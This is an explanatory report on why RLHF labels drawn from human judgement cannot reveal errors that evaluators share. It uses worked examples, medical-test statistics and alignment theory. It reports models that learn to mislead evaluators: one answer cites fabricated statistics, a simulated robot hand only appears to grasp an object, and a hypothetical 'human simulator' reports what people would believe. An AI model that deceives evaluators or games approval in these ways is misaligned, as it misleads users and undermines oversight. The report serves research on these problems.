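# Errors that human evaluators share, and why labels made from human judgement cannot reveal them

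## Human judgement as training signal and as measure of success

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on human judgement at two points. During training, people rate or compare sample answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Afterwards, people rate the trained model's answers, and developers use those ratings to measure how well the training worked. When many raters make the same mistake, such as accepting fluent wrong answers, the training rewards those answers and the later ratings count them as an improvement.

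In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which a human evaluator approved a wrong answer. They gave a language model a passage on open-access journals, which are free to read, and asked whether redirecting funds would improve the publications or bring publishers more money. The model wrongly answered that publishers would get more money. It supported this with what looked like a quotation, which named two researchers and cited a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. Wen and colleagues class these statistics as fabricated. The evaluator, who had three minutes to check the answer against the passage, agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before RLHF, the model had given the same wrong answer with a vaguer argument and no figures. Over the whole experiment, the share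 of answers that evaluators approved rose after training, while the share that were correct barely changed. The report discusses the details and criticisms of this result later.

Fortune (2023) reported that contract workers for Google, without specific expertise, were assessing chatbot answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes. In a Guardian article quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), another rater of Google's AI products described doing dozens of tasks a day at ten minutes each. Google says, in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that such ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. By that account, the raters' judgement is a measure of success even where it is not a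 training signal.

### How ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Nobody can write down a formula for this reward when the goal is a helpful reply or a good summary. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating people, rate highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described the method for programs acting in simulated environments, and later researchers applied it to language models. RLHF has three steps.

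Developers begin by collecting judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early assistant, and had them rank four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Most projects ask for comparisons because marks out of ten are unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives inconsistent values as the reason for comparing pairs.

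Next they fit a reward model. People are too slow to judge every answer that training runs through (Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes on at most 60,000 human labels), so a second model takes over. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual assumption that links these numbers to people's choices, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

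P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If both answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is one half. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and at two points it is about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include whether A is true, so the reward model learns what makes people choose an answer, and correctness matters only to the extent that it affects their choices.

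Then comes the optimisation. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. No person takes part at this stage. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

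The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is that the reward model was trained on answers resembling the starting model's, so its scores for very different text may be unreliable. Developers can also repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and refitting the reward model.

Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to apply the same pressure, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With n = 1,000, the winner is the highest-scoring of a thousand answers, whether because it is good or because it has some feature that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took n as high as 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers like the method because they can increase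 the pressure by changing one number. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger n also makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Overoptimisation means pushing a training reward so far that the reward it stands for levels off or falls.

RLHF is no longer the only way to train a model after pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check. But such checks exist only for some tasks and capture a narrow notion of quality, so Liu and colleagues treat them as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement. Recent commercial models are also still trained on preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists such data among the material used for reinforcement learning.

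### Three rewards and the gaps between them

The word "reward" has so far had several meanings, which need to be kept separate to understand the rest of the subject. Wen and colleagues distinguish three.

The true reward is what the designers want, which in most of the relevant studies is a correct answer. The human reward is the judgement of the available evaluators, who usually work under a time limit or without expert knowledge. The training reward is the score the model is optimised against. It is an inexpensive, automatic proxy for the human reward and most often comes from a reward model.

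A programming task from the same experiment used all three rewards. A program earned the true reward if it passed every test in a prepared set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. The human reward was the verdict of a student who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. In a pilot study, such evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues gave the training reward to programs that passed the two simplest tests in the set.

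The first of two gaps is between the training reward and the human reward, where the automatic score fails to predict what people would say. If longer answers are usually better in the comparisons people make, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will then write answers that are too long. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. People who read these answers can object to their length.

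The other gap, between the human reward and the true reward, arises when people's verdicts are wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the classic example, in which a simulated robot was trained to grasp objects by people judging video clips of its attempts. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. Even if the reward model had predicted the viewers' verdicts perfectly, the robot would still have been holding nothing. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that viewers could judge depth.

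For any single answer the arithmetic is simple:

training reward − true reward = (training reward − human reward) + (human reward − true reward)

If each reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and both the reward model and the viewers gave the robot's trick a 1, then the first bracket is 0 and the whole discrepancy is in the second. Gao and colleagues make the same distinction between a mismatch of reward model and labels and a mismatch of labels and what people intend, and they cite the robot as an example of the second kind.

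### Random error and shared error

Some mistakes in human judgements are random errors, which vary from one evaluator or occasion to the next. For example, an evaluator may skip a paragraph or misread a question when a colleague would not. Averaging judgements reduces these errors. If each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of misjudging an answer, a majority vote among 25 of them is wrong less than 2% of the time.

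A shared error is a mistake that evaluators of one kind tend to make in the same direction. If a wrong answer is so persuasive that 70% of these evaluators would accept it, a single evaluator has a 30% chance of catching the error, while a majority vote of 25 has less than a 2% chance. Adding evaluators makes the result worse because the vote becomes more likely to match what most evaluators of that kind believe, which in this case is false.

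Formal descriptions of RLHF often give random error its own symbol. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for instance, treats a piece of feedback as a function of the example and of random noise. A shared error does not average out, so it must be part of the function itself, which represents how people judge, rather than the noise term.

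Agreement between evaluators is a poor guide to whether they share errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and called this rate quite high. The disagreements show that individual verdicts vary, but the agreement is harder to interpret, because two people who fall for the same argument also agree.

Labellers probably shared an error in the 2019 summarisation work of Ziegler and colleagues. Their model, a version of GPT-2, learned to summarise mostly by copying whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts, with each comparison decided by a majority of three. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this explained such a strong preference.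 They suspected that labellers were mainly checking for copied text because the check is quick. If so, taking the majority of three labellers could not correct the error, because all three had the same reason to hurry.

### Three measures on ten answers

Researchers who want to know how far evaluators go wrong use three measures. The approval rate is the share of outputs that evaluators judge correct. The evaluation error rate is the share of outputs on which the evaluator's verdict differs from the true reward. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge correct. Here are ten invented answers:

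| Answer | True reward | Evaluator's verdict | Is the verdict right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | correct | correct | yes |
| 2 | wrong | correct | no |
| 3 | correct | correct | yes |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | yes |
| 5 | correct | wrong | no |
| 6 | wrong | correct | no |
| 7 | correct | correct | yes |
| 8 | wrong | correct | no |
| 9 | correct | correct | yes |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | yes |

The evaluator approves seven of the ten answers, an approval rate of 70%, although only five of the ten are correct. It misjudges four answers (2, 5, 6 and 8), an evaluation error rate of 40%. It approves three of the five wrong answers, a false positive rate of 60%.

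Suppose training changes only answer 4. The model might find the right solution, or it might give a more persuasive argument for the same wrong one. If the evaluator approves the new answer, the approval rate is 80% in both cases. If the model found the right solution, correctness rises to 60% and the evaluation error rate stays at 40%. If it only argued better, correctness stays at 50% and the evaluation error rate rises to 50%.

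The false positive rate rises to 80% (four of five) when the model only argues better, but it also rises, to 75% (three of four), when the model truly improves, because a wrong answer that the evaluator used to catch is no longer counted. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

### Who fills in the column of truth

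The approval rate requires only the column of verdicts. The other two measures also require the column of true rewards, which a study fills in with gold labels, the labels it treats as the truth. A gold label may come from something like a complete set of tests for a program, but it is often human-derived, meaning it comes from evaluators' judgements or from a model trained on them. Even in the case of the open-access journals, three to five human readers per question produced the answer key, though they had no time limit.

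Much of the field treats human verdicts as the truth without comment. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) refers to the "true" reward model and specifies in brackets that this means humans, treating the human reward and the true reward as the same thing. Liu and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard in 2026. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that most researchers use one to five raters per item and assume this is enough to find a single correct answer, but finds that it is often too few to capture how much raters naturally disagree. Adding more raters of the same kind is a sound way to capture that disagreement, but it doesn't correct an error they share.

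Evaluators are often the same people who supplied the training data. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT also carried out its main evaluation. To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of those 40 people, Ouyang and colleagues brought in a separate group who had produced no training data. The new group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on the quirks of particular individuals. But the new group came from the same vendors and did the same kind of work, so they would have shared any mistake typical of such workers.

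Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A good result, they wrote, shows that the model has fitted the human reward, but not whether the human evaluations capture what anyone really cares about. Suppose an experiment optimises a model against a training reward, then scores it with gold labels from the same kind of person who supplied the training ratings. Can it measure the gap between training reward and human reward, the gap between human reward and true reward, or both?

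## Why labels taken from human judgement cannot show the errors people share

Such an experiment can measure only the gap between the training reward and the human reward. A little algebra shows why. For any one output, write a human-derived gold label as

gold label = true reward + b + noise

Here b is the shared error, expressed as the average amount by which evaluators of this kind overrate or underrate the output, and the noise is random error. The reward model learned from people of the same kind, so

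training reward = gold label + fitting error

The fitting error covers whatever the reward model failed to learn about how people judge. An experimenter who has both numbers can subtract one from the other:

training reward − gold label = fitting error

The designers would like to know something else:

training reward − true reward = fitting error + b + noise

The shared error cancels out of the gap the experimenter can measure. In a real study, the labels that train the reward model and the labels that score the result come from different sessions, so the noise doesn't cancel exactly, but it averages out over many outputs. The shared error is the same in both sessions. Experiments like that of Gao and colleagues, which plot a training reward against a gold label, can therefore show how the fitting error grows under optimisation, but not what happens to b.

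Optimisation also tends to increase the shared error, b. Suppose the true reward, b and the fitting error vary independently across a model's possible answers, each following a bell curve. Best-of-n selection picks an answer whose training reward is far above average, and each component contributes to the excess in proportion to its variance. If b varies as much as the true reward and the fitting error is negligible, half of the gain in the gold label comes from shared error rather than true reward. A better reward model doesn't change this ratio, because it only reduces the fitting error.

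### A worked example

Suppose a model gives right answers, plainly wrong answers and persuasive wrong answers. Evaluators approve 90% of the right ones, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 80% of the persuasive wrong ones. Training leaves the number of right answers unchanged but makes most of the wrong ones persuasive. For 100 invented answers, the numbers are:

| Kind of answer | Approval rate | Answers before | Answers after | Approved before | Approved after |
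| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 90% | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Persuasive wrong | 80% | 10 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| All | | 100 | 100 | 61 | 79 |

With training, the approval rate rises from 61% to 79% while correctness stays at 50%. The false positive rate rises from 32% (16 of 50 wrong answers) to 68% (34 of 50). The average b, which is the approval rate minus the percentage of correct answers, rises from 11 points to 29, so the whole 18-point increase in approval is an increase in shared error.

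An experimenter who sees only the approval rate could conclude that training had made more answers correct. Approval would have reached the same 79% if training had instead turned plainly wrong answers into right ones until about 76% of answers were correct. The rate of agreement between evaluators doesn't reveal the problem either. Two evaluators who judge independently agree on 82% of right answers and on 68% of both kinds of wrong answer, because they disagree equally often whether the approval rate is 20% or 80%. Overall, they agree 75% of the time both before and after training.

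A majority vote can't correct a shared error, and here it enlarges the apparent gain. Suppose five evaluators judge each answer independently and the majority decides:

| | One evaluator | Majority of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers approved | 90% | 99.1% |
| Plainly wrong answers approved | 20% | 5.8% |
| Persuasive wrong answers approved | 80% | 94.2% |
| Approval before training | 61% | 61.3% |
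| Approval after training | 79% | 87.8% |
| Apparent gain | 18 points | 26.5 points |

When evaluators vote, they approve fewer of the plainly wrong answers and more of the persuasive wrong ones. Training turned 30 plainly wrong answers into persuasive wrong ones, so voting makes the apparent gain larger. With a very large panel, it would approach 30 points. The extra evaluators would also reduce the statistical uncertainty, so the experimenter would be more confident in the larger gain even though it isn't real.

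### Medical tests that make the same mistakes

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because doctors often have no perfect test against which to check a new one. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. If two tests err independently, the chance that both detect an ill person is the product of their sensitivities. In 1985 Vacek gave the correction for tests that don't, which Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, write as

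P(both positive, if the person is ill) = S₁ × S₂ + covariance

The covariance measures how much the tests tend to detect and miss the same ill patients. If each test has a sensitivity of 80% and their errors are independent, 64% of ill patients test positive on both. At the largest possible covariance, 0.16, both tests detect the same 80% and miss the same 20%, so checking one against the other reveals none of the missed cases.

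Storey, Huang and colleagues constructed a less extreme case in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2015). Blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid, detects only about half of true cases, though it gives no false alarms. They imagined a new test with 80% sensitivity whose results among ill people have a correlation of 0.4 with those of blood culture. The covariance is then 0.08, so both tests detect 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 48% of ill people. Since culture detects 50%, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 48/50, or 96%. If the tests' errors were independent, the comparison would give the correct 80%.

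Errors in the reference labels can make a classifier look less accurate than it is if they are independent of the classifier's errors, and more accurate if they are correlated with them. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was right 80% of the time and a reference that was right 90% of the time. When their errors were independent, the classifier's apparent accuracy was 74%, because the reference marked some of its correct answers as wrong. When every error in the reference fell on a case that the classifier also got wrong, the apparent accuracy was 90%. Foody also scored a classifier no better than a coin toss against a reference with 30% correlated error. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which should be 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier, was as high as 0.65.

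A short formula covers both of Foody's accuracy figures. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

apparent accuracy = 1 − (test's error rate) − (reference's error rate) + 2 × (share of cases both get wrong)

The apparent accuracy is too high exactly when more than half of the reference's errors fall on cases that the test also gets wrong. This also applies to the 100 invented answers if each answer is treated as a claim that it is correct. After training, the model is wrong on 50% of them and the evaluators misjudge 39%, rejecting 5 right answers and approving 34 wrong ones. The model and the evaluators are both wrong about those 34. The formula gives 1 − 0.50 − 0.39 + 0.68 = 0.79, which is the approval rate.

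Correlated errors between a test and its reference do not always make the test look more accurate than it is. In *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) criticised the assumption that they do. In one of their cases, both the test and the reference have 80% sensitivity and specificity, and their errors have a moderate positive dependence. The test's sensitivity then looks too low when the disease is rare and too high when it is common, while its specificity looks too high when the disease is rare and too low when it is common. Human approval can likewise understate a model's quality, for instance if evaluators reject many correct answers because they find them implausible. The algebra shows only that a human-derived label can't reveal the size or direction of the error.

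Medical tests usually share errors for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone trying to score well. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) gives several: two tests may rely on the same biological mechanism, severe cases may be easier for every test to detect, and a different parasite may cause false positives on a range of tests. A persuasive style is like that other parasite, since it leads many evaluators to approve answers that lack the property they are looking for. However, training on approval rewards a model for whatever produces false positives, whereas the parasite is not selected for its ability to fool tests.

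### What the pattern of votes can recover

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often observers err without knowing the truth about any single case. In latent class analysis, they treat the truth as a hidden variable and look for the error rates that best fit the observed pattern of verdicts. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, explain why this takes three observers. The unknowns are the prevalence of the disease and each observer's false positive and false negative rates, which makes seven for three observers. Three yes-or-no verdicts can combine in eight ways, but only seven of the eight frequencies are independent because they must add up to 100%. With two observers, there would be five unknowns and only three independent frequencies.

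The method requires that evaluators err independently once the truth is fixed. Persuasive wrong answers violate this condition even if the evaluators never speak to each other. When one evaluator approves a wrong answer, the answer is probably persuasive, so the next evaluator is likely to approve it too.

Applied to the votes of three evaluators in the worked example, latent class analysis would give these results:

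| | Estimated before | Estimated after | True before | True after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 60% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 23% | 32% | 68% |

The method sorts answers into two groups by how people vote on them, and people vote on persuasive wrong answers much as they vote on right ones. Its estimates therefore show a large rise in correctness and almost no change in how easily evaluators are fooled. The method fits the votes perfectly because seven unknowns can match seven numbers exactly, so there is no sign of a problem in the data.

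More elaborate latent class models include a term for dependence between observers. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that the estimates can be biased when this term has the wrong form, and that with few tests the usual checks may not distinguish the right form from a wrong one. Dendukuri and Joseph note that standard methods need at least four tests to estimate the dependence. With fewer, the answer depends on what the statistician assumed beforehand, even with unlimited data. They illustrate this with 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, whom doctors had examined for the intestinal worm *Strongyloides*. A stool examination found it in 25% and a blood test in 77%. These results would fit equally well if the stool examination were perfect and the blood test gave many false alarms, or if the blood test were perfect and the stool examination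 missed most cases. Only outside knowledge, such as the fact that stool examinations often miss the worm, makes one explanation more plausible than the other.

Shared errors can also make the most independent observer look like the least accurate one. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that when some observers' errors depend on one another, latent class analysis underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of independent observers. In an example from Walter and Irwig's review, three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and the analysis estimated that the second reader had the highest rates of both false alarms and missed cases. Walter and Irwig suggest that he may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but add that correlated errors in the other two readers would also fit the results.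 Similarly, a specialist who rejects a fluent wrong answer that two lay evaluators accept could appear to be the least accurate of the three.

*Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Torrance-Rynard and Walter, 1997) reports that ignoring dependence between tests often biases the estimates only slightly, though the bias is larger when a disease is rare and the tests have low specificity. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also finds that the bias is generally small when the hidden cause of the dependence has a moderate effect. But the largest possible dependence comes from a hidden two-valued trait that strongly affects both tests, and persuasiveness in the worked example is close to this worst case, since it raises approval of a wrong answer from 20% to 80%. Training also makes the trait more common, and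 the estimate of correctness goes from 10 points too high before training to 38 points too high after it.

### Preferences and mistakes in the same behaviour

The medical methods at least assume a definite fact behind the votes, such as whether a patient has typhoid. Researchers who want AI systems to learn human goals have asked more generally whether anyone can infer people's goals from their actions, given that people make mistakes.

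In his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. He argued that even then, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable account of what the person wants. The usual approach combines a goal with a model of error, and the simplest such model is random noise. But human mistakes are systematic, so a learner that models them as noise will treat many of them as part of the goal. This matters most for a system meant to outperform the person, because it has to identify which parts of the person's behaviour not to copy.

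The Bradley–Terry–Luce formula used in RLHF has this kind of error model, which allows for chance but has no term for the shared error b. If people usually choose a persuasive wrong answer over a dull right one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, and more comparisons of the same kind only make its estimate of the difference more precise.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned the difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

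p(R) = π

For every possible reward function, some planner yields exactly the observed behaviour, because we can choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose an evaluator approves correct answers and persuasive wrong ones. Her verdicts fit the natural interpretation, that she wants correct answers and is sometimes fooled, but they fit equally well if she wants persuasive answers and judges them without error. They also fit if she wants everything she rejects and always acts against her own wishes, because reversing both the reward and the planner that turns it into choices leaves her behaviour unchanged.

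Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when many fit the data, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An account that treats the evaluator as flawless needs little more than a description of her behaviour and the rule that she wants whatever she does. A sensible account has to separate her wishes from her biases, which takes a longer program. The reversed account is about as short as the sensible one. These results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, a notion nobody has defined precisely, and Armstrong and Mindermann present them as semi-formal.

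They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, and that observation can't supply these. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is behaving irrationally. For factual questions, most people would readily assume that evaluators want correct answers. That assumption rules out the stranger interpretations of the evaluator's verdicts, but it doesn't settle which of the answers she approved are correct.

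### The human simulator

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, examines a case in which an AI system has information that the people training it lack. The system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it in place. The system's internal calculations may register the theft, so the designers use cases labelled by people to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

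Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant knowledge inside the system and reports it. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera, and gives that as its answer. Where people judge correctly, the two give identical answers. They differ only when the camera fools people:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
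| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in place, picture accurate | safe | safe | safe |
| Diamond stolen, picture accurate | stolen | stolen | stolen |
| Diamond stolen, picture faked | stolen | safe | safe |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, the labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. If the data also include the third, the human simulator scores better. In the earlier notation, the direct translator returns the true reward and the human simulator returns the true reward plus b, which is what human labels contain once the noise has averaged out. Better data and a larger network can therefore reduce the fitting error to zero and still produce a human simulator. The same problem arises whenever raters see only part of what a model did, because they can't favour the better of two outcomes that look identical to them.

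The designers could remove the incentive to prefer the simulator by leaving out every case where people might be wrong, but they would first have to recognise those cases. Both reporters would then fit the labels equally well, so the designers would also need some reason to expect training to produce the direct translator. The three researchers considered several ways to favour it, such as penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, and described a possible counterexample to each. These worst-case counterexamples show that success on human labels doesn't guarantee a direct translator, but they don't show how often training would produce a simulator in practice.

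### How accurate a model of human error has to be

If designers could describe people's mistakes, they could correct for them, but the description would never be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much damage small inaccuracies do when a learner infers a reward from demonstrations rather than ratings. Such a learner assumes a model of how people act given what they want, usually one in which they choose better actions more often, and picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

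Hong and colleagues' pessimistic result applies when actions vary continuously, like the force on a steering wheel. For any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose true reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The researchers construct this person by changing behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. In their illustration, the person favours one narrow range of actions by a factor of a billion, and only when the reward takes an extreme value. The range is too narrow to affect the overall difference between person and model, but it contains the observed action.

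Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because someone would have to place the quirks exactly where the data fall. That is a fair point about demonstrations, but it is less reassuring for RLHF, where optimisation determines which outputs people see next and favours those they overrate.

The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

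expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when the data determine the reward more precisely. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so improving the model of human behaviour reliably helps.

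Their experiments agreed with this bound. In small grid worlds with lava to avoid, simulated people were either short-sighted or underestimated how often a move would go astray. For a spacecraft-landing game, the researchers collected demonstrations from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's assumed model came closer to how these players behaved, its estimate of the landing pad's position improved, and no small inaccuracy in the model led to a disastrous error.

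This is good evidence that a roughly correct model of human error is useful. It doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that a learner with the right model of the person could identify a single true reward. In their experiments, the researchers also knew the true goal independently of the players' behaviour, because they had placed the landing pad themselves. Designers can rely on the bound to guarantee a small error only if they know that their model is close to how people actually err. When an evaluator accepts persuasive wrong answers, designers can check whether their model is close only by learning which of the approved answers were wrong.

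### When evaluators differ

The shared error cancels completely only if the people who supply the gold labels make the same mistakes as the people who supplied the training labels. If they don't, and the noise has averaged out,

training reward − gold label = fitting error + b(training) − b(gold)

The measured gap now includes any part of the error that the second group doesn't share. That group might have more time, like the readers without a time limit who wrote the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading questions. It might have more skill, like a pharmacist checking advice about doses. Or it might have more information, like a viewer with a second camera, who would have seen at once that OpenAI's simulated robot hand was holding nothing.

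In the worked example, suppose that a more careful panel approves only 40% of the persuasive wrong answers instead of 80%, and judges the other answers as before. Its overall approval rate rises from 57% to 63% during training, a gain of 6 points, whereas the ordinary evaluators reported a gain of 18. The comparison therefore exposes 12 points of the illusion. Adding people to the careful panel would eventually remove the rest, because most of its members judge persuasive wrong answers correctly, and a majority vote with enough members would reject nearly all of those answers.

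The comparison shows only that the groups differ. To conclude that the careful panel is closer to the truth, an experimenter needs a reason to trust it, such as access to a source the others never saw. Without such a reason, the same figures could come from a panel that is too suspicious of well-written answers. The careful panel may also share some errors with the ordinary evaluators. If an answer cites an invented statistic and neither group can look it up, most members of both may approve it, and their labels will barely differ.

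## What the true reward is made of in existing testbeds

An experiment can expose a shared error only if its gold labels come from a source that doesn't fully share it. Most research on overoptimisation uses a known-true-reward testbed, which optimises a flawed reward and measures the damage with a second reward that is treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues built the testbed that most later studies copy, and its second reward is a model of human raters.

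### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far developers can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judges would have had to provide a very large number of labels, because the effects are small and each curve needs many measurements. Instead, the researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on its contractors' rankings for InstructGPT, and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used a language model to write pairs of answers and always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

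As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline.

The gap between the two scores measures only the proxy's fitting error, because the contractors' shared error, b, cancels, as does any mistake the gold model makes in imitating them. Such mistakes could matter under heavy optimisation, because the answer selected from 60,000 may look unlike anything the contractors ranked, and the gold score alone can't show whether they would have liked it.

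Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setting leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. Their examples of this mismatch include labellers choosing an answer that only appears to match their intent, and the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann formalised. They also note that results from the synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones, for instance because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture.

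A model may judge differently from people, and people may be wrong. Later studies have mentioned the first caveat more often than the second.

### What later studies kept

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* rebuilt the experiment with openly available models. The gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. To test whether a group of proxies is harder to exploit than one, the researchers trained five on the same labels with different random seeds. They then optimised either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, both methods practically eliminated overoptimisation.

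These methods work when the five models make different mistakes. If the labels favour persuasive wrong answers, all five models learn to favour them, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The paper proposes other datasets, larger models and regularly updated human feedback as next steps, but its discussion does not return to the mismatch between labels and intent.

The researchers did simulate one human weakness, annotators' frequent disagreement, by flipping a random 25% of the training labels in some runs. Other studies use similar noise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) flipped 15% in one test. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew labels from the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, which changed 33.6% of them.

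The noise in these three studies does not favour any particular kind of answer, so it imitates only random error. If 25% of labels are flipped at random, 75% still favour the answer with the higher gold score, so a reward model with enough data can recover the original order. To imitate a shared error, an experimenter could flip labels only where the flip favours the more confident answer. The unflipped gold score would then serve as the true reward, and the experimenter could measure how much damage the planted error does.

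Another experiment shows that a reward model can serve as the "gold" standard in a study whatever its quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024; a different team from Wen, Zhong and colleagues) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random. Each model took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as proxies. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, its scores barely fell under optimisation. When it was trained on data with 15% of labels flipped, its scores fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies. The amount of overoptimisation therefore depended on which model the researchers treated as the truth. The paper's theoretical analysis represents a proxy as the gold reward plus independent noise, which again leaves out any error the two share.

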